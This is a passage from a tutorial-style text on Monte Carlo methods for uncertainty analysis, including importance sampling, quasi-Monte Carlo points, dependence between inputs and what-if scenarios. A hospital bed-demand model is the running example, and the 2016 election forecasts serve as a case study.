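3. Give each run a weight, which is the probability density of its inputs under the original distributions divided by their density under the proposal. A run that needs just over 608 beds has a weight of 0.00099, and one that needs 680 has a weight of 0.00019.
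4. Add up the weights of the runs that pass 608 beds, and divide by the number of all runs.

The proposal draws each combination too often or too rarely by a known factor. The weight cancels that factor, so the average is still correct. In this example, about 420 runs give the same 10% relative error that previously took a million.

The best possible proposal would draw only from the region where the event happens, in proportion to the original probabilities. Every weight would then equal the probability being sought, so a single run would be enough, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the answer. Real models also have no formula for the most likely dangerous combination of inputs, so the analyst has to use runs to search for it. *HOLMES* treats this search as a classification problem with only a few known failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous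 Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that the estimate's variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs, though a well-designed proposal can reduce this growth.

The serious danger is a proposal that concentrates runs in the wrong place. Suppose that on one day in 5,000 a burst water main closes most of the hospital's wards and causes a crisis, whatever the demand. The true chance of a crisis is then about 0.03%. If the analyst shifts admissions and stays as before but leaves the chance of a burst main alone, there is a 92% chance that 420 runs contain no burst. In that case the estimate will be near 0.01%, with a reported relative error of 10%, and will miss two thirds of the risk.

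According to *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025), the method works so long as the proposal can produce every outcome that counts as a failure. The hospital's proposal meets this condition because it can produce a burst main, but that ensures a correct estimate only with enough runs. Mixing several proposals, one for each known danger, and running a modest plain simulation alongside are both sensible protections. The plain simulation would contain two burst mains on average in 10,000 runs.

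A small reported error does not guarantee that there are enough runs. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) used 100 tosses of a fair coin to stand in for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity whose exact value is 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small even where the estimate was well off, because the sample was missing the rare sequences that carry most of the weight, and the remaining weights looked similar. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking how much of the total weight belongs to the heaviest run, and trusting the estimate only if that share is small, say below 1% on average. They also construct a case that defeats this check, in which one outcome holds just over half of the probability but the proposal distribution almost never draws it. The check fails there because no calculation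 on the runs alone can detect a region that none of them sampled.

### Sampling error and real uncertainty

People most often misread a simulation by treating its sampling error as the whole uncertainty. A 95% interval built from the standard error gives a range for the result the model would produce with unlimited runs, and the real frequency of shortages can be well outside it.

The hospital's 8.2% chance of needing more than 340 beds is based on an estimated median stay of 6 days. If the true median is 5.4 days, the chance is 3.5%, and if it is 6.6 days, the chance is 15.6%.

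| Runs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval from sampling error | Range if the median stay is 5.4 to 6.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 6.5% to 9.9% | 3.5% to 15.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.087 | 8.0% to 8.3% | 3.5% to 15.6% |
| 10 million | 0.0087 | 8.16% to 8.19% | 3.5% to 15.6% |

About 12 billion runs would establish the figure as 8.178%, and that many runs is feasible for a model that consists of one multiplication. All four digits would be correct for the model, but the figure would still depend on the guess about the length of stay.

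Even 1,000 runs are nearly enough here. If uncertainty about the inputs gives the 8.2% estimate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, sampling error from 1,000 runs raises the total to √(3² + 0.87²), or 3.1 points, and a million runs would lower it by only 0.1 points. Collecting a hundred independent days of data on length of stay, from conditions like this winter's, would help far more. It would let us estimate the median to within about 3% and narrow the range in the last column to between 6.5% and 10.1%.

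For rare events the gap is much wider, because they depend on the extremes of the inputs, where data are sparsest. The log-Laplace distribution fitted the head nurse's answers about admissions as well as the lognormal did, but using it instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the probability of needing more than 608 beds from 0.01% to 0.57%. Importance sampling can estimate either probability to within a few percent, but it can't show which is more accurate.

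## When do quasi-Monte Carlo points do better than random ones?

Random sampling needs four times as many runs to halve its error. It is inefficient partly because random points clump, so some runs nearly repeat earlier ones while other combinations of inputs go untried. Quasi-Monte Carlo uses points constructed to fill the input space evenly. For some models, ten thousand of these runs are as accurate as a hundred million random ones, but for others they are hardly more accurate than the same number of random runs.

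### Reversing the digits

The simplest construction is a sequence that J. G. van der Corput published in 1935. The runs are numbered from 0, and each run's value comes from writing its number in binary, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point. Run 6 is 110 in binary, which reverses to 011, so its value is 0.011 in binary, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375.

The analyst reads each point as a percentile, so 0.75 stands for the level that demand stays below on 75% of days. Suppose the hospital's demand is a single input, lognormal with median 240 beds and log standard deviation 0.25. The point 0 would mean a demand of zero beds, so the analyst adds 1/16, half the spacing between points, to every point in the table.

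| Run | Binary | Reversed | Point | Point + 1/16 | Beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 163.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 249.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 212.4 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 299.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 192.3 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 271.2 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 230.7 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 352.2 |

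The eight demands average 246.4 beds, which is 1.2 below the exact figure of 247.6. The average of eight random runs would have a standard error of 22 beds. The sequence works because each new point lands in a gap left by earlier points. Even-numbered runs fall in the lower half of the range and odd-numbered runs in the upper half. Any four consecutive runs put one point in each quarter, any eight put one in each eighth, and so on.

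A grid of eight equally spaced values would have done as well here, but grids become impractical with many inputs. Running every combination of just three values for each of ten inputs takes 59,049 runs.

### Several inputs

The hospital cannot use the same sequence for admissions and for length of stay, because every busy day would then come with long stays. In 1960 John Halton solved this problem by reversing digits in a different prime base for each input: base 2 for the first, base 3 for the second, base 5 for the third. In base 3 the sequence begins 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/9. For the first two inputs, any 72 consecutive points include exactly one in each cell of an 8-by-9 grid.

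Halton's points get worse as inputs are added. The tenth and eleventh inputs use bases 29 and 31, so their early points are (1/29, 1/31), (2/29, 2/31) and so on, almost along a diagonal. The first runs of a model with eleven inputs would therefore pair low values of one with low values of the other, and high with high. Shuffling the digits removes much of this pattern.

In 1967 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed how to use base 2 for every input, by combining the binary digits of the run number differently for each one. With two inputs, each square of a 4-by-4 grid contains one of the first 16 Sobol' points. So does each of 16 vertical strips, each of 16 horizontal strips, and each cell of an 8-by-2 or 2-by-8 grid. This balance weakens as the number of inputs grows, but in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, Owen (2026) recommends a scrambled version of these points as the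 default.

### Why the classical error bound gives no error bar

Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of points is. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a box with one corner at zero should hold a share of the points equal to its volume. The star discrepancy, D\*, is the largest difference between the actual share and the volume over all such boxes. For the eight van der Corput points it is 1/8, and adding 1/16 to each point reduces it to 1/16. For random points D\* shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of points, and for the best constructions it shrinks nearly as fast as 1/n.

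The Koksma-Hlawka inequality connects this to the error of a simulation:

|estimate − exact average| ≤ D\* × V

Here V is the Hardy-Krause variation of the model's result, which with one input is the sum of all its rises and falls. For the chance of needing more than 340 beds, with demand again as the single input, the result jumps once, from 0 to 1. V is therefore 1, and the error cannot exceed 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. In the table, one run in eight exceeds 340 beds, which gives an estimate of 12.5%. The exact chance is 8.2%, so the error is 4.3 points, within the bound. For the average demand, V is infinite because a lognormal demand has no upper limit. The inequality then gives no bound, although the actual error was only about one bed.

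With more inputs, an analyst usually cannot compute either factor. The best known method of computing D\* takes time proportional to n^(1+s/2) for s inputs, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations for 1,024 points and ten inputs. For a smooth model with ten inputs, V is a sum of 1,023 integrals, each typically harder to compute than the average the analyst wanted. General formulas for D\* do not help because they contain the factor (ln n)^(s−1)/n, which is about 36,000 in this case, although D\* can never exceed 1. The inequality shows that evenly spread points can beat random ones, but an analyst cannot use it to check whether they have done so in a particular simulation.

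### Scrambling the points

Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo solves this by putting some randomness back. The usual procedure is:

1. Generate n Sobol' points, where n is a power of 2, with one coordinate for each input.
2. For each input, cut the range from 0 to 1 in half and swap the halves with probability 1/2. Do the same, independently, inside each half, each quarter and so on.
3. Convert the points to input values, run the model at each and average the results.
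4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh scrambles until there are ten averages.
5. Use the mean of the ten as the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √10 as its standard error.

The swaps move whole blocks, so every cell that held one point still holds one. Each point on its own is now equally likely to be anywhere, so the estimate is correct on average. Scrambling can also improve accuracy. For smooth models the standard error falls nearly as n^(−3/2), so doubling the points divides it by about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for random sampling. Even in bad cases, the variance with scrambling never exceeds a fixed multiple of the variance of random sampling, though for Sobol' points that multiple can be large when there are many inputs.

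The analyst has to divide the runs between larger point sets, which improve the estimate, and more scrambles, which make its error easier to judge. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2025) describes a large test by Pierre L'Ecuyer and colleagues of how few scrambles are enough. They built 95% confidence intervals for 2,400 combinations of function, point set and number of scrambles, and counted a failure when the intervals contained the exact answer clearly less than 94% of the time. The percentile bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the averages from the scrambles, failed in 1,689 cases. The ordinary interval based on Student's t-distribution (for ten scrambles, the estimate plus or minus 2.26 standard errors) failed in three, all with only five scrambles. Owen therefore advises using at least ten scrambles and Student's t.

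This success is surprising because scrambled estimates often do not follow a bell curve. They tend to be nearly symmetric, with an occasional estimate far from the rest. Such an outlier widens the t-interval, which then contains the exact answer more often than intended. *Quasi-Monte Carlo confidence intervals using quantiles of randomized nets* (2025) proposes a narrower interval. In the paper's tests, it runs from the second smallest to the second largest of nine estimates. If each estimate is equally likely to be above or below the exact answer, this interval misses it 20 times in 512, or 3.9%. Its miss rate in the tests stayed close to that figure, whereas the t-intervals became too wide.

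All of these intervals rely on approximations. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, studied intervals with guaranteed coverage for results that must lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. The guarantee makes the intervals wider. With ten scrambles, the oldest interval of this kind, Hoeffding's, extends 43 percentage points on each side of the estimate. The newer ones are narrower but still work best with many scrambles of small point sets, which gives up much of the accuracy of quasi-Monte Carlo. An analyst choosing a number of beds can reasonably do without the guarantee, but one who must certify a safety limit may need it.

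### Using the points as designed

Choosing a round number of runs, such as 1,000, is harmless with random numbers but can make quasi-Monte Carlo points less accurate. Sobol' points are balanced at powers of 2, and Owen (2020) warns in *On dropping the first Sobol' point* that 1,000 of them may well be less accurate than 512. The extra 488 points leave some cells with two points and others with one. An analyst who wants more accuracy should therefore double the number of points rather than add batches of a fixed size.

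Many programs skip the first Sobol' point because it is zero for every input. With 16 points and two inputs, replacing it with the seventeenth leaves one of the 16 squares empty and puts two points in another. Replacing one point changes the estimate in proportion to 1/n, which for a smooth model is much larger than the error with the original points. Skipping the first point can therefore increase the error by a factor of about √n, or 32 for 1,024 points. Owen found a clear loss of accuracy in a ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Scrambling moves the first point away from zero, so programs don't need to skip it.

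Thinning, which means keeping only every second or every tenth point, is worse. In the hospital's table, runs 0, 2, 4 and 6 all fall in the lower half of the range. Their average demand is about 200 beds, and none exceeds 260. In 2020 MATLAB's Sobol' function still had options for skipping and thinning, although both were off by default.

The model also has to take each input from the same column of the point set in every run. Simulations written for random numbers usually draw the next number whenever they need one, and rewriting them takes some work. Owen regards software as the biggest limit on the use of these methods.

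### Why some models gain more than others

Owen compared scrambled Sobol' points with random sampling on several engineering formulas, using ten scrambles and the same total number of runs for both methods. The table shows how many times lower the variance was with Sobol' points.

| Formula | 1,024 points | 8,192 points | 65,536 points | 524,288 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borehole (flow of water through a drilled hole) | 10,600 | 26,000 | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |
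| Robot arm (distance from the base to the hand) | 3.4 | 28 | 123 | 585 |

The variance of a random-sampling estimate is inversely proportional to the number of runs. To match 10,240 Sobol' runs (ten scrambles of 1,024 points), random sampling would therefore need about 109 million runs on the borehole but only 35,000, or 3.4 times as many, on the robot arm. Ten scrambles estimate a variance only roughly, so the 3.4 could easily be off by a factor of two, but that is small next to the three-thousandfold difference between the borehole and the robot arm.

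Both formulas have eight inputs, so the difference must come from how the inputs combine. The output of any model with independent inputs can be split into an overall average, the separate effect of each input, the extra effect of each pair, and so on, and the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. For the hospital's demand, A × L, the separate effects of admissions and length of stay account for 98.6% of the variance. The remaining 1.4% comes from their combination, since long stays add more beds on busy days. The effective dimension is the smallest number r for which effects involving at most r inputs make up at least 99% of the variance. The hospital's demand has an effective dimension of two, because the separate effects fall just short of 99%.

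Sobol' points cover each input almost perfectly and most pairs well, but they do little better than random points on combinations of many inputs, because there are too many combinations to cover. Cutting each of ten inputs in half gives 1,024 cells. A model with hundreds of inputs can still gain if its output depends mostly on the inputs singly or in pairs. In the 1990s quasi-Monte Carlo did unexpectedly well on financial valuations with 360 inputs, and in a similar mortgage problem that Owen and two colleagues later analysed, the separate effects of the inputs made up about 99.96% of the variance.

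The borehole's flow depends mostly on the radius of the hole. In the robot arm, whether bending one joint brings the hand closer depends on the angles of the other joints, so no joint has much of a consistent effect on its own. This is probably why quasi-Monte Carlo points help the arm so little until there are many of them. Such differences are hard to see from a formula and impossible to see when the model is a large program, so the practical test is to run a few scrambles of the points and look at the spread of the estimates.

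Latin hypercube sampling, which is popular in engineering, lies between random sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo. For N runs, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into N slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and pairs the values of the different inputs at random. This covers each input evenly, but not combinations of inputs. With many runs, it removes nearly all the error due to the inputs' separate effects but not the error due to their interactions. For the hospital's average demand, it divides the variance of the estimate by about 69, which cuts the standard error with 1,000 runs from 2.0 beds to 0.24.

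Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015), in *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, measured how fast the error fell with the number of runs N for all three methods. A larger exponent means that the error falls faster:

| Test function | Random | Latin hypercube | Sobol' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 inputs, a few of them dominant | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 100 equally important inputs, weak combined effects | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
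| 10 equally important inputs, strong combined effects | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Latin hypercube sampling clearly beat random sampling only when many inputs mattered about equally and acted almost separately. In those cases it could also beat Sobol' points when there were few runs. Kucherenko and colleagues consider such models rare and Sobol' points the safer choice. They also point out that a Latin hypercube cannot be extended, because adding a run changes all the slices, whereas Sobol' points can be added one at a time. However, the estimate from Sobol' points is most reliable only after each doubling of the number of points.

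### Sharp edges

Quasi-Monte Carlo gains less when estimating an exceedance probability, which decision-makers often want. When the hospital estimates the chance of needing more than 340 beds, each run counts as 0 or 1. A day with 50 admissions exceeds the limit only if stays are longer than 6.8 days, so neither input decides the result alone. The separate effects of the inputs make up 49% of the variance, compared with 98.6% for average demand. Latin hypercube sampling therefore only halves the variance of the estimate, and the standard error with 1,000 runs falls from 0.87 percentage points to 0.62.

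Sobol' points do better than random ones here, though by less than they do for a smooth average. If the two inputs are drawn as a square divided into 32 × 32 smaller squares, each small square contains one of 1,024 Sobol' points. A curve separates the combinations that need more than 340 beds from those that do not. The exact position of a point matters only in the 63 small squares that the curve crosses, so all the error comes from those squares. If each point fell independently within its square, the standard error would be at most √(63 × 1/4)/1,024, or 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for random sampling. With n points, the curve crosses about 2√n squares, so the error falls roughly as n^(−3/4). That is faster than random sampling, but the exponent is only half that for a smooth average.

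With more inputs, the curve becomes a surface that cuts through a larger share of the cells. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary* (He, 2017) proves that, under mild conditions, the error falls at least about as fast as n^(−0.67) for two inputs and n^(−0.53) for ten. The rate for ten inputs is hardly better than the random rate of n^(−0.5). When the edge depends on one input alone, as with "more than 50 admissions", the error falls nearly as fast as 1/n.

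A model can also contain jumps that are not obvious. Beck, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Adaptive Finite Element Multilevel Quasi-Monte Carlo*, simulated a physical system with a program that chose a finer or coarser calculation grid for each set of inputs. The results jumped when the program switched grids, which reduced the gain from quasi-Monte Carlo. A hospital model that opens wards in blocks of 20 beds would have the same problem.

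Sometimes the analyst can remove an edge by averaging over one input exactly. For a run with 50 admissions, the hospital can calculate the 20% chance that stays exceed 6.8 days and record 0.20, instead of drawing a length of stay and recording 0 or 1. The result then varies smoothly with admissions, so evenly spread points work well again. The standard version of this method requires the result to rise or fall consistently with the input that the analyst averages over. Bed demand always rises with length of stay, but the model that Beck and colleagues studied did not meet this requirement.

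Even the best quasi-Monte Carlo points reduce only sampling error. They would barely help the hospital, because its model runs in an instant and uncertainty about its inputs already outweighs the sampling error from 1,000 random runs. For a flood model that takes an hour per run, even the robot arm's factor of 3.4 would cut four years of computing to fourteen months.

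## What happens when uncertain inputs move together?

Every figure for the hospital so far assumes that admissions and length of stay are independent, but they may well not be. An influenza wave brings in elderly patients who recover slowly, so busy days could go with long stays. Busy days could also go with short stays, if doctors send patients home early when the wards are full.

Analysts who don't consider whether inputs are related usually end up treating them as independent, because many programs draw each input separately unless the user specifies a relation. Ferson noted in 1996 that this was the default in Crystal Ball and @Risk, two widely known simulation packages, and that several other commercial tools could not simulate correlations.

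A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. If the logarithms of admissions and stay have correlation ρ, the variance of the logarithm of demand is 0.20² + 0.15² + 2ρ × 0.20 × 0.15. The exact results for four values of ρ are:

| Correlation | Average demand (beds) | Chance of needing over 260 | Over 340 | Over 608 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
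| −0.5 | 243.9 | 33% | 2.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0 | 247.6 | 37% | 8.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 251.4 | 40% | 12.6% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 255.2 | 41% | 16% | 0.40% |

A correlation of 0.5 hardly changes the chance of needing more than 260 beds. It raises the chance of needing more than 340 by about half, and the chance of needing more than 608 elevenfold. The average shortage with 260 beds rises from 19.5 to 26.8 beds.

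PetroWiki's *Challenges with probabilistic models*, a guide for petroleum engineers, explains that when two inputs are positively correlated, more runs combine two large values or two small ones, which widens the distribution of their sum or product. The correlation also raises the average of the product but leaves the average of the sum unchanged. If the hospital's admissions and lengths of stay are positively correlated, multiplying their averages therefore underestimates average demand.

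### Putting dependence into a simulation

Making admissions and length of stay move together in the hospital model takes a one-line change. The program draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. It uses z₁ for admissions as before, and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂ for length of stay. With ρ = 0.5, the second expression is 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂, which still has a standard deviation of 1, so the distribution of stays does not change.

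Many inputs do not have such convenient distributions. Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method in 1982 that works for any shape, by rearranging the values after the program has drawn them:

1. Draw the values of each input independently.
2. Make a second table of the same size, with one column of normal random numbers for each input, and give its columns the correlation wanted.
3. Rearrange each input's values so that the smallest goes to the run where that input's random number is smallest, the next smallest goes to the run with the next smallest number, and so on.

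Pairing the same input values differently can change a simulation's results. The five illustrative runs at the start gave an average demand of 256.4 beds and an average shortage of 24.1. If the analyst pairs the longest stay with the busiest day, the second longest with the second busiest, and so on, the same ten values give averages of 258.6 and 27.8 beds.

This method sets the rank correlation, which is the correlation between the positions of the values in sorted order. Taking logarithms does not change the order, so admissions and stays have the same rank correlation as their logarithms. This makes the method convenient for skewed inputs.

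A copula is a more general way to describe dependence. It is the joint distribution of the inputs after each value is replaced by its percentile. The program draws a set of percentiles from the copula and looks up the value of each input at its percentile. The formula with z₁ and z₂ amounts to a normal copula, and reordering with normal random numbers gives nearly the same result. Other copulas can have the same correlation but pair the values differently.

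The hospital might avoid these choices for ordinary days. If its records give admissions and average stay for the same days, the program can pick past days at random and use both values from each. This keeps whatever relation the two had, but it only produces combinations that have already happened.

### What a correlation leaves open

One of Ferson's problems concerns the product of two lognormal quantities, A and B. A has median 2 and a standard deviation about a tenth of its mean, and B has median 5 and a standard deviation about a fifth of its mean. If A and B are independent, their product exceeds 14 with a probability of 6.5%. But Ferson did not specify whether they are independent, and without that information the probability could be anything from 0 to 25%.

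The product can exceed 14 at most 23.9% of the time, however A and B are related. It can exceed 14 only if A is above about 2.32 or B is above about 6.03, because those two numbers multiply to 14. A is above its threshold 6.6% of the time and B 17.3% of the time, which add up to 23.9%. (Ferson's slightly higher figure comes from a method that approximates the distributions in steps.) If A and B are perfectly correlated, the product exceeds 14 only 13% of the time. In the worst case, high values of A and high values of B occur on different occasions, each time with the other input just large enough for the product to pass 14.

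When the dependence between inputs is unknown, some analysts vary the correlation from −1 to 1 and report the range of results. Here that would give 0 to 13%, about half the true range. For the hospital, this method gives at most a 16% chance of needing more than 340 beds, but by the argument above the chance could be as high as 31%.

Knowing the correlation between inputs is not enough to determine the output distribution either. In Ferson's next problem the correlation is zero, which does not guarantee independence, though many people would assume it does. Suppose that on half of the hospital's days the stay has the same percentile as admissions, and on the other half it has the opposite one, so that a day at the 90th percentile for admissions is at the 10th for stays. The logarithms of the two inputs then have zero correlation, and each input keeps its own distribution. The chance of needing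 more than 340 beds is 8.0%, almost the same as under independence, but the chance of needing more than 608 is 0.2%, about twenty times the chance under independence.

The last two problems in this group specify a correlation of 0.3, one as an ordinary correlation and the other as a rank correlation. A simulation with a normal copula would give about 8.7%, but infinitely many joint distributions have that correlation. Ferson wrote in 1996 that nobody knew how to compute the narrowest bounds in such a case.

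The differences are largest at the extremes, and tail dependence measures them. It is the chance that one input is extreme when the other is, as "extreme" comes to mean rarer and rarer values. A normal copula with any correlation below 1 has none. Student's t-copula does. It divides both normal random numbers by the same random quantity, so when that quantity is small, both inputs are extreme together. With a correlation of 0.5, and three degrees of freedom for the t-copula, the chances are:

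| If admissions are in their top ... | Chance that stays are too: independent | Normal copula | t-copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 31% |

A simulation with a normal copula treats the worst days for admissions as nearly unrelated to the worst days for length of stay, even if the two move together the rest of the time. That is probably wrong for a hospital facing a pandemic. Records seldom contain enough days when both are extreme to show which copula fits better. In 900 days, the normal copula predicts about one day on which both inputs are in their top 1%, and the t-copula predicts about three.

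The full bounds are a poor basis for staffing because no hospital manager would believe the dependence that produces the 31% limit. But repeating the simulation with two or three plausible copulas takes little work and shows whether the preferred number of beds depends on the choice of copula. Analysts in newer fields often skip this step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list copulas among the tools for estimating the risks of advanced AI, and write that published estimates in that field tend to overlook dependence between events.

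### The 2016 election forecasts

An American presidential candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to whoever wins there. In 2016 several forecasters combined state polls into a probability that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. The Huffington Post gave her 98.0%, Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium 98 to 99%, Drew Linzer's Votamatic 88%, and Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight 71%. In a review of the polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018) describe the typical high-profile forecast as about 90%.

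According to Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), every poll-based model's best guess was that Clinton would win the same states, with 323 electoral votes. The forecasters disagreed about how far the polls could be wrong, above all in every state at once.

*Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, reports that FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance of winning Wisconsin, two of the decisive states. If polling errors in the two states were independent, his probability of winning both would be 3.8%. If the errors were as strongly correlated as possible, that probability would be 16.5%. The gap widens with each additional state an underdog needs.

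Wang's method isolates this effect because it has a single setting for the shared error. The program first works out the electoral votes as though polling errors in different states were independent. It then finds how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie, which two days before the vote was 2.6 points. Last, it compares this lead with a shared error drawn from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* (2016), Wang explained that choosing the size of that error had been a matter of judgement, and that a setting of 1.1 points would give 95%. Applying the same formula to the same lead with other settings gives:

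| Shared error (points) | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |

Wang's setting was below one point. After the election, the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to a setting of about four points. The difference in this one setting therefore accounts for nearly the whole spread between the published forecasts.

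Some evidence supported the low setting. Over the previous six presidential elections, the final polls had missed in a common direction by only 0.6 points on average. Votamatic's *Final 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016) made a similar argument from the 2012 election, when Obama beat the polls in eight of the 15 close states and Romney beat them in the other seven. But each election gives only one example of a shared error, however many states it has, just as ten winters of records give the hospital only ten examples of how winters differ.

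Including correlations is not enough if the shared error is set too small. The Huffington Post's forecasters correlated the states using their voting patterns from 1932 to 2012. But they based the size of a national polling miss on the uncertainty in their average of national polls, which shrinks as polls accumulate even if the polls share a fault. They simulated the election 10 million times, so the sampling error of their 98.0% probability was about 0.004 percentage points. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) reports a different problem in *Election forecasting updating error*. He and a colleague correlated the errors in their state forecasts but treated the errors in estimates from early voting as independent, and their probability came out close to 100%.

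Trump won with 306 electoral votes. Across the states, his margin averaged 5 points better than Votamatic's polling averages had indicated. He carried Florida and North Carolina, where he had trailed by 2 points; Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where he had trailed by 5; and Michigan, where he had trailed by 7. Quanta Magazine (2016) compared the mistake with the one banks made before the 2007 crisis, when they misjudged the probability of mass mortgage defaults.

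In *Looking ahead* (2016), Wang wrote that the setting for the shared error should have been five times as large. The Huffington Post's forecaster conceded that Silver had been right to warn that the polls could all err in the same direction. Linzer maintained that no reasonable model based on polls could have predicted a Trump victory. That is fair as a comment on the best guess, but the forecasters also published probabilities. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance, about fourteen times the Huffington Post's 2%. One election cannot show that 29% was the right figure, but it is good evidence against 2%.

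Forecasters can also link uncertain inputs too weakly. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examined FiveThirtyEight's simulations of the 2020 election. In the runs where Trump won California, one of the most Democratic states, he won the whole election only 60% of the time. Anything that could win him California would surely win him most other states too. The article conjectures that the forecasters had added a large, independent error to each state. This looks cautious for any one state, but it weakens the link between states in extreme outcomes, where it should be strongest.

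Newer election models explicitly include the uncertainty that states share. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), about a model for *The Economist*, discusses how much a surprising poll in Ohio should change the forecasts for other states. Silver (2024), in *2024 presidential election model methodology update*, kept the 2020 model with few changes. Its most common outcome, in 20% of simulations, was that Trump would win all seven swing states, which he did. If the states had been independent coin tosses, he would have won all seven in 0.8% of simulations. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) found that two common factors drove most of the variation in voters' preferences across states in the same race.

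Congressional elections are less closely linked, because each race has its own candidates. Silver still runs 40,000 joint simulations of the 2026 races, arguing that forecasting each one separately would miss years like 2016. In late July, the 2026 polling model from the polling site FiftyPlusOne allowed for a national shift that moves every seat, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and for about 5 more points of movement in each seat alone. A later step in the model also lets similar states and districts share errors.

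### One set of draws for several models

Dependence also gets lost between models. Large organisations seldom model everything together, and PetroWiki warns that feeding one model's results into the next can cause problems when correlations are significant. Suppose two smaller hospitals near the first each simulate their own winter demand, which is normally distributed with a mean of 200 beds and a standard deviation of 40. Each reports a 95th percentile of 266 beds. The regional health authority wants the 95th percentile of their combined demand, and adds the two figures to get 532.

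That is correct only if the two hospitals are always busy on the same days. If their demands are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 40√2, or about 57 beds, and its 95th percentile is 493. Combined demand then exceeds 532 on only 1% of days. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile is 514. The error grows with the number of models. With ten such hospitals, all independent, total demand would exceed the sum of their 95th percentiles on about one day in ten million.

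Adding percentiles can also understate the combined risk. Suppose each of the two hospitals has a 4% chance on any day of losing 100 beds to a burst water main. The 95th percentile of each hospital's loss is zero, so the two percentiles add up to zero. But if the bursts are independent, the chance that at least one hospital loses its beds is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is 100. Averages can always be added, but combining percentiles requires the joint distribution, which two separate reports do not contain.

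Sam Savage, who named the flaw of averages, has long promoted a practical remedy, which is to store the draws and share them. A sample library is a table with one row for each run and one column for each uncertain input that more than one model uses. Savage calls a library coherent if its rows preserve the relations between the columns. It works as follows:

1. A specialist draws, say, 10,000 rows of influenza severity, weather and staff sickness, with whatever dependence the evidence supports.
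2. Each hospital's model reads row 1 in its first run, row 2 in its second, and so on. If row 17 contains a severe influenza wave, run 17 is a severe winter day in every model.
3. Each model stores its results in the order of the runs.
4. The authority adds the results row by row and sorts the 10,000 totals to find the percentile it wants.

The hospitals do not need to agree on a correlation between their demands, because it arises from the influenza they share. Each hospital can share a column of results without sharing its model. Storage is not a problem, since 50 inputs and 10,000 runs make only half a million numbers. The easiest mistake is to sort a column before combining it with the other. If the hospitals send sorted results, the authority will pair the worst run of one with the worst run of the other and get 532 again.

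A library links the models only through the inputs it contains. If staff sickness is missing and each hospital's model draws its own values, sickness among the simulated nurses at one hospital will be independent of sickness at the other, even during the same influenza wave.

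## How are what-if scenarios combined with random sampling?

The hospital can sample daily admissions from a distribution because it has ten winters of records. It has no records for a new virus variant or a year when few people accept the vaccine, and its managers may disagree about how likely either is. Analysts usually treat these cases as scenarios and use random sampling for the ordinary variation within each one.

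### A simulation in every cell

The scenarios and the options form a grid, and the analyst fills it in as follows:

1. Write down the scenarios as rows and the options as columns.
2. For each scenario, work out how it changes the input distributions.
3. Run a full Monte Carlo simulation for each combination of scenario and option.
4. Enter the result that matters, such as an exceedance probability, in that cell.

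Suppose a severe variant would multiply the hospital's admissions by 1.3, low vaccination would multiply them by 1.15, and both together by 1.3 × 1.15, or 1.495. Median demand would then rise from 240 beds to 359 in the worst case, with the same relative spread around it. The exact chances of needing more beds than the hospital has staffed are:

| Scenario | 260 beds | 300 beds | 340 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
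| Neither | 37% | 19% | 8% |
| Low vaccination | 59% | 37% | 20% |
| Severe variant | 77% | 56% | 37% |
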